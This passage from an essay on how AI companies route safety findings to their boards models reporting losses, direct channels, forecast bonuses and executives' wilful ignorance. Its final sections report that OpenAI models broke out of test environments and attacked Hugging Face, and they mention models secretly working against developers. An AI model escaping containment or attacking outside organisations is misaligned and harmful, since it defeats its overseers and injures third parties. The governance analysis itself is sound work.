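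The company also has 200 minor findings a year. If staff wrongly send 5% of these through the channel, the directors get 10 minor items along with five serious ones. About half of the serious ones would have reached them anyway, so the directors read roughly four minor items for each serious finding they would otherwise have missed, which seems worthwhile. If staff wrongly send 20%, the ratio rises to about 16 to one, and directors may start to skim.

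This calculation optimistically assumes that the channel fails independently of the reporting line. An evaluator who keeps quiet for fear of a manager may distrust the channel too. If everyone on a team has come to see a fault as normal, as Vaughan thought people at NASA had, nobody will report it by any route. Scott Sagan similarly warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, writing about guards at nuclear sites, that more security forces may produce less security. One of his reasons was common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

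In every row of the table, the channel carries five serious findings a year. The rows differ only in how many of the lost findings it recovers.

| Share of lost findings that the channel rescues | Chance that a serious finding reaches the board | Serious findings a year that arrive by both routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 76% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 63% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 56% | 4.5 |
| None | 51% | 5.0 |

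Counting messages can't distinguish these cases, but checking how many also appear in the executives' reports can help. If nearly all of them do, the directors still can't conclude that the executives report everything, because both routes may lose the same findings. An outside evaluator with a different employer and different habits is less likely to miss the same ones.

### What reaches the board now

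The unedited estimate itself bypasses the review layers, but only for results from planned evaluations, because nobody fills in a form for something an engineer happens to notice. Suppose six of the 10 serious findings come from planned tests and four turn up elsewhere. Suppose also that the changes in rewards and credit lead each layer to pass on 90% of warnings instead of 80%. That improvement is a guess, since no experiment has measured it.

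| Reporting line | From planned tests (out of 6) | From elsewhere (out of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| With unedited estimates | 4.8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| With new rewards and credit as well | 5.4 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| With an independent direct channel as well | 5.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |

If the rewards change nothing and each layer stays at 80%, the full design delivers 8.4 findings. If the rewards work but the channel recovers only a tenth of what the other routes lose, it delivers 8.5. A company that could afford only one step should probably choose the unedited estimate, which costs little and provides a large part of the gain.

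The log, the forecasts and the auditor don't appear in the table because they mainly affect whether the figures are right. The table also leaves out dangers that no test uncovered. If a company's tests were poor, its board would still not know about these dangers, even with perfect reporting.

### How the remedies can interfere

Hobson and colleagues' experiment raised the worry that paying for accuracy may weaken the conscience that already keeps people honest. A small loss of conscience would cancel the benefit. In the model of shading, misreporting already costs an evaluator $50 per squared percentage point, and a bonus of $50,000 per unit of Brier score adds only $5. If the bonus makes honesty feel like a commercial matter and the $50 falls to $40, the total drops to $45. An evaluator with $10,000 riding on the launch would then shade beliefs that lie up to 14.9 points above the threshold,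 compared with 14.1 before the company paid for accuracy.

When only $500 depends on the launch, the same loss of scruples raises the limit from 3.2 points to 3.3. That is a good reason to remove launch rewards before introducing any bonus for forecasts.

The recorded estimate can also be wrong because evaluators know who will read it. Some may write 40% when they believe 30%, so that nobody can blame them later, while others may write a lower number than they believe. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes and incident reports may become open to compelled disclosure once a company shares them with outside evaluators, and that staff under observation may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. An evaluator could similarly discuss a worrying result with colleagues and agree on a presentable number before filling in the form. Comparing first estimates with the second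 team's results would reveal consistent overestimates or underestimates, but only after several years of forecasts.

Extra routes may also make people on the old one less careful. Sagan's other two concerns were social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. If team leads and executives assume the board will hear the bad news from someone else, and evaluators also become less careful, each layer might pass on only 60% of warnings. The reporting line would then deliver 22%, and the independent channel would bring the total to 61%. That is still better than the original 51%, but the gain would shrink from about 24 percentage points to 10. A board might overcompensate by accepting a 25% risk because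 it now trusts the figure.

### Decision makers who would rather not know

All of these steps assume that bad news changes decisions. Critics can point to OpenAI, where two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

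That warning went straight to people with the power to act, with no team lead softening it, and they put the schedule first. It's unclear from the story what the board knew, so an unedited report to the directors might have made a difference. But if the directors wanted a launch as much as the executives did, they could have made the same choice.

Some AI safety researchers expect this to be normal. They doubt that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, which would have to show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is very small, perhaps well under 1%. For a system that outperforms top human experts, a company would need security that could withstand attacks by the most capable states and strong evidence that the model wasn't secretly working against it. Without both, it would have to pause, possibly for years, and lose its place at the frontier. Executives who consider their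 own company more responsible than its rivals could sincerely conclude that pausing would make the world less safe. On this view, even an accurate estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe would probably not stop them.

Decision makers may also avoid learning the figure. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants in experiments like Grossman's, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when participants received the information. In *Inconvenient Truths*, people avoided information more when acting on it would cost them more, while the size of the benefit to others made little difference. If executives behave similarly, they will be most likely to avoid the figure for the most valuable launches, however many people are at risk.

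That reluctance affects the people below them. In *The social construction of ignorance*, Soraperra, van der Weele and colleagues (2023) paired uninformed decision makers with informed senders. The senders suppressed almost 30% of inconvenient information, partly because of what they believed the decision maker wanted. About a third of decision makers avoided senders who passed such information on. An executive with the same preference would gradually promote discreet team leads, who would filter findings without being told to. Some of the distortion in a reporting line may therefore serve the wishes of the person at the top.

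The same research gives some reason for hope, since 60% of participants did not avoid the information and having it made people more generous on average. Better reporting also matters even to selfish directors when a danger is cheap to fix. In the earlier example, a selfish board would accept an expected loss of $150 million rather than give up a launch worth $1 billion. But if six weeks of repairs would fix the safeguard and the delay would cost $100 million, the same board would wait if it knew the risk was 30%. If the reported risk were 15.4%, the expected loss would appear to be $77 million and the board would launch.

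### What a written warning changes

A dated warning can also expose a director to more blame for ignoring a danger. *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) reports an experiment in which third parties could punish someone whose decision had affected another person. They punished wilfully ignorant decision makers less than informed ones when the outcome was unfair, but more when it was fair. Ignorance therefore offers the most protection when things go wrong. A director who has automatically received the evaluator's 30% can no longer claim ignorance.

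In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, seeking court-ordered changes and any profits from practices the state considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is much harder to defend than missing one. A court may soon have to decide which happened, and a log of who received which warning would help it do so.

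Outside pressure can slow a company down. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that in August, after the attack became public, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and Alabama opened an investigation. That slowdown followed actual harm, so it is weak evidence that a warning alone would have been enough.

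In the invented launch, outsiders lose $4 billion if the safeguard breaks. If the only alternative is to abandon the launch, a selfish board facing a 30% risk will do so only if it expects the company to pay for a large enough share of outsiders' losses. That share is about 71% if the launch is worth $1 billion and about 21% if it is worth $400 million. Few companies expect to pay 71%, but a written warning could plausibly raise the expected share above 21%.

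Fear of liability may also lead a company's lawyers to advise evaluators to give their estimates by phone instead of in writing, or to advise the board to drop automatic delivery. Publishing the procedure as part of the company's safety framework would make that harder in California, where such commitments are now legally binding. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it launched a coding model, according to Fortune (2026). But this only helps if the company publishes the procedure, and executives who would rather not know the estimates have little reason to publish it.
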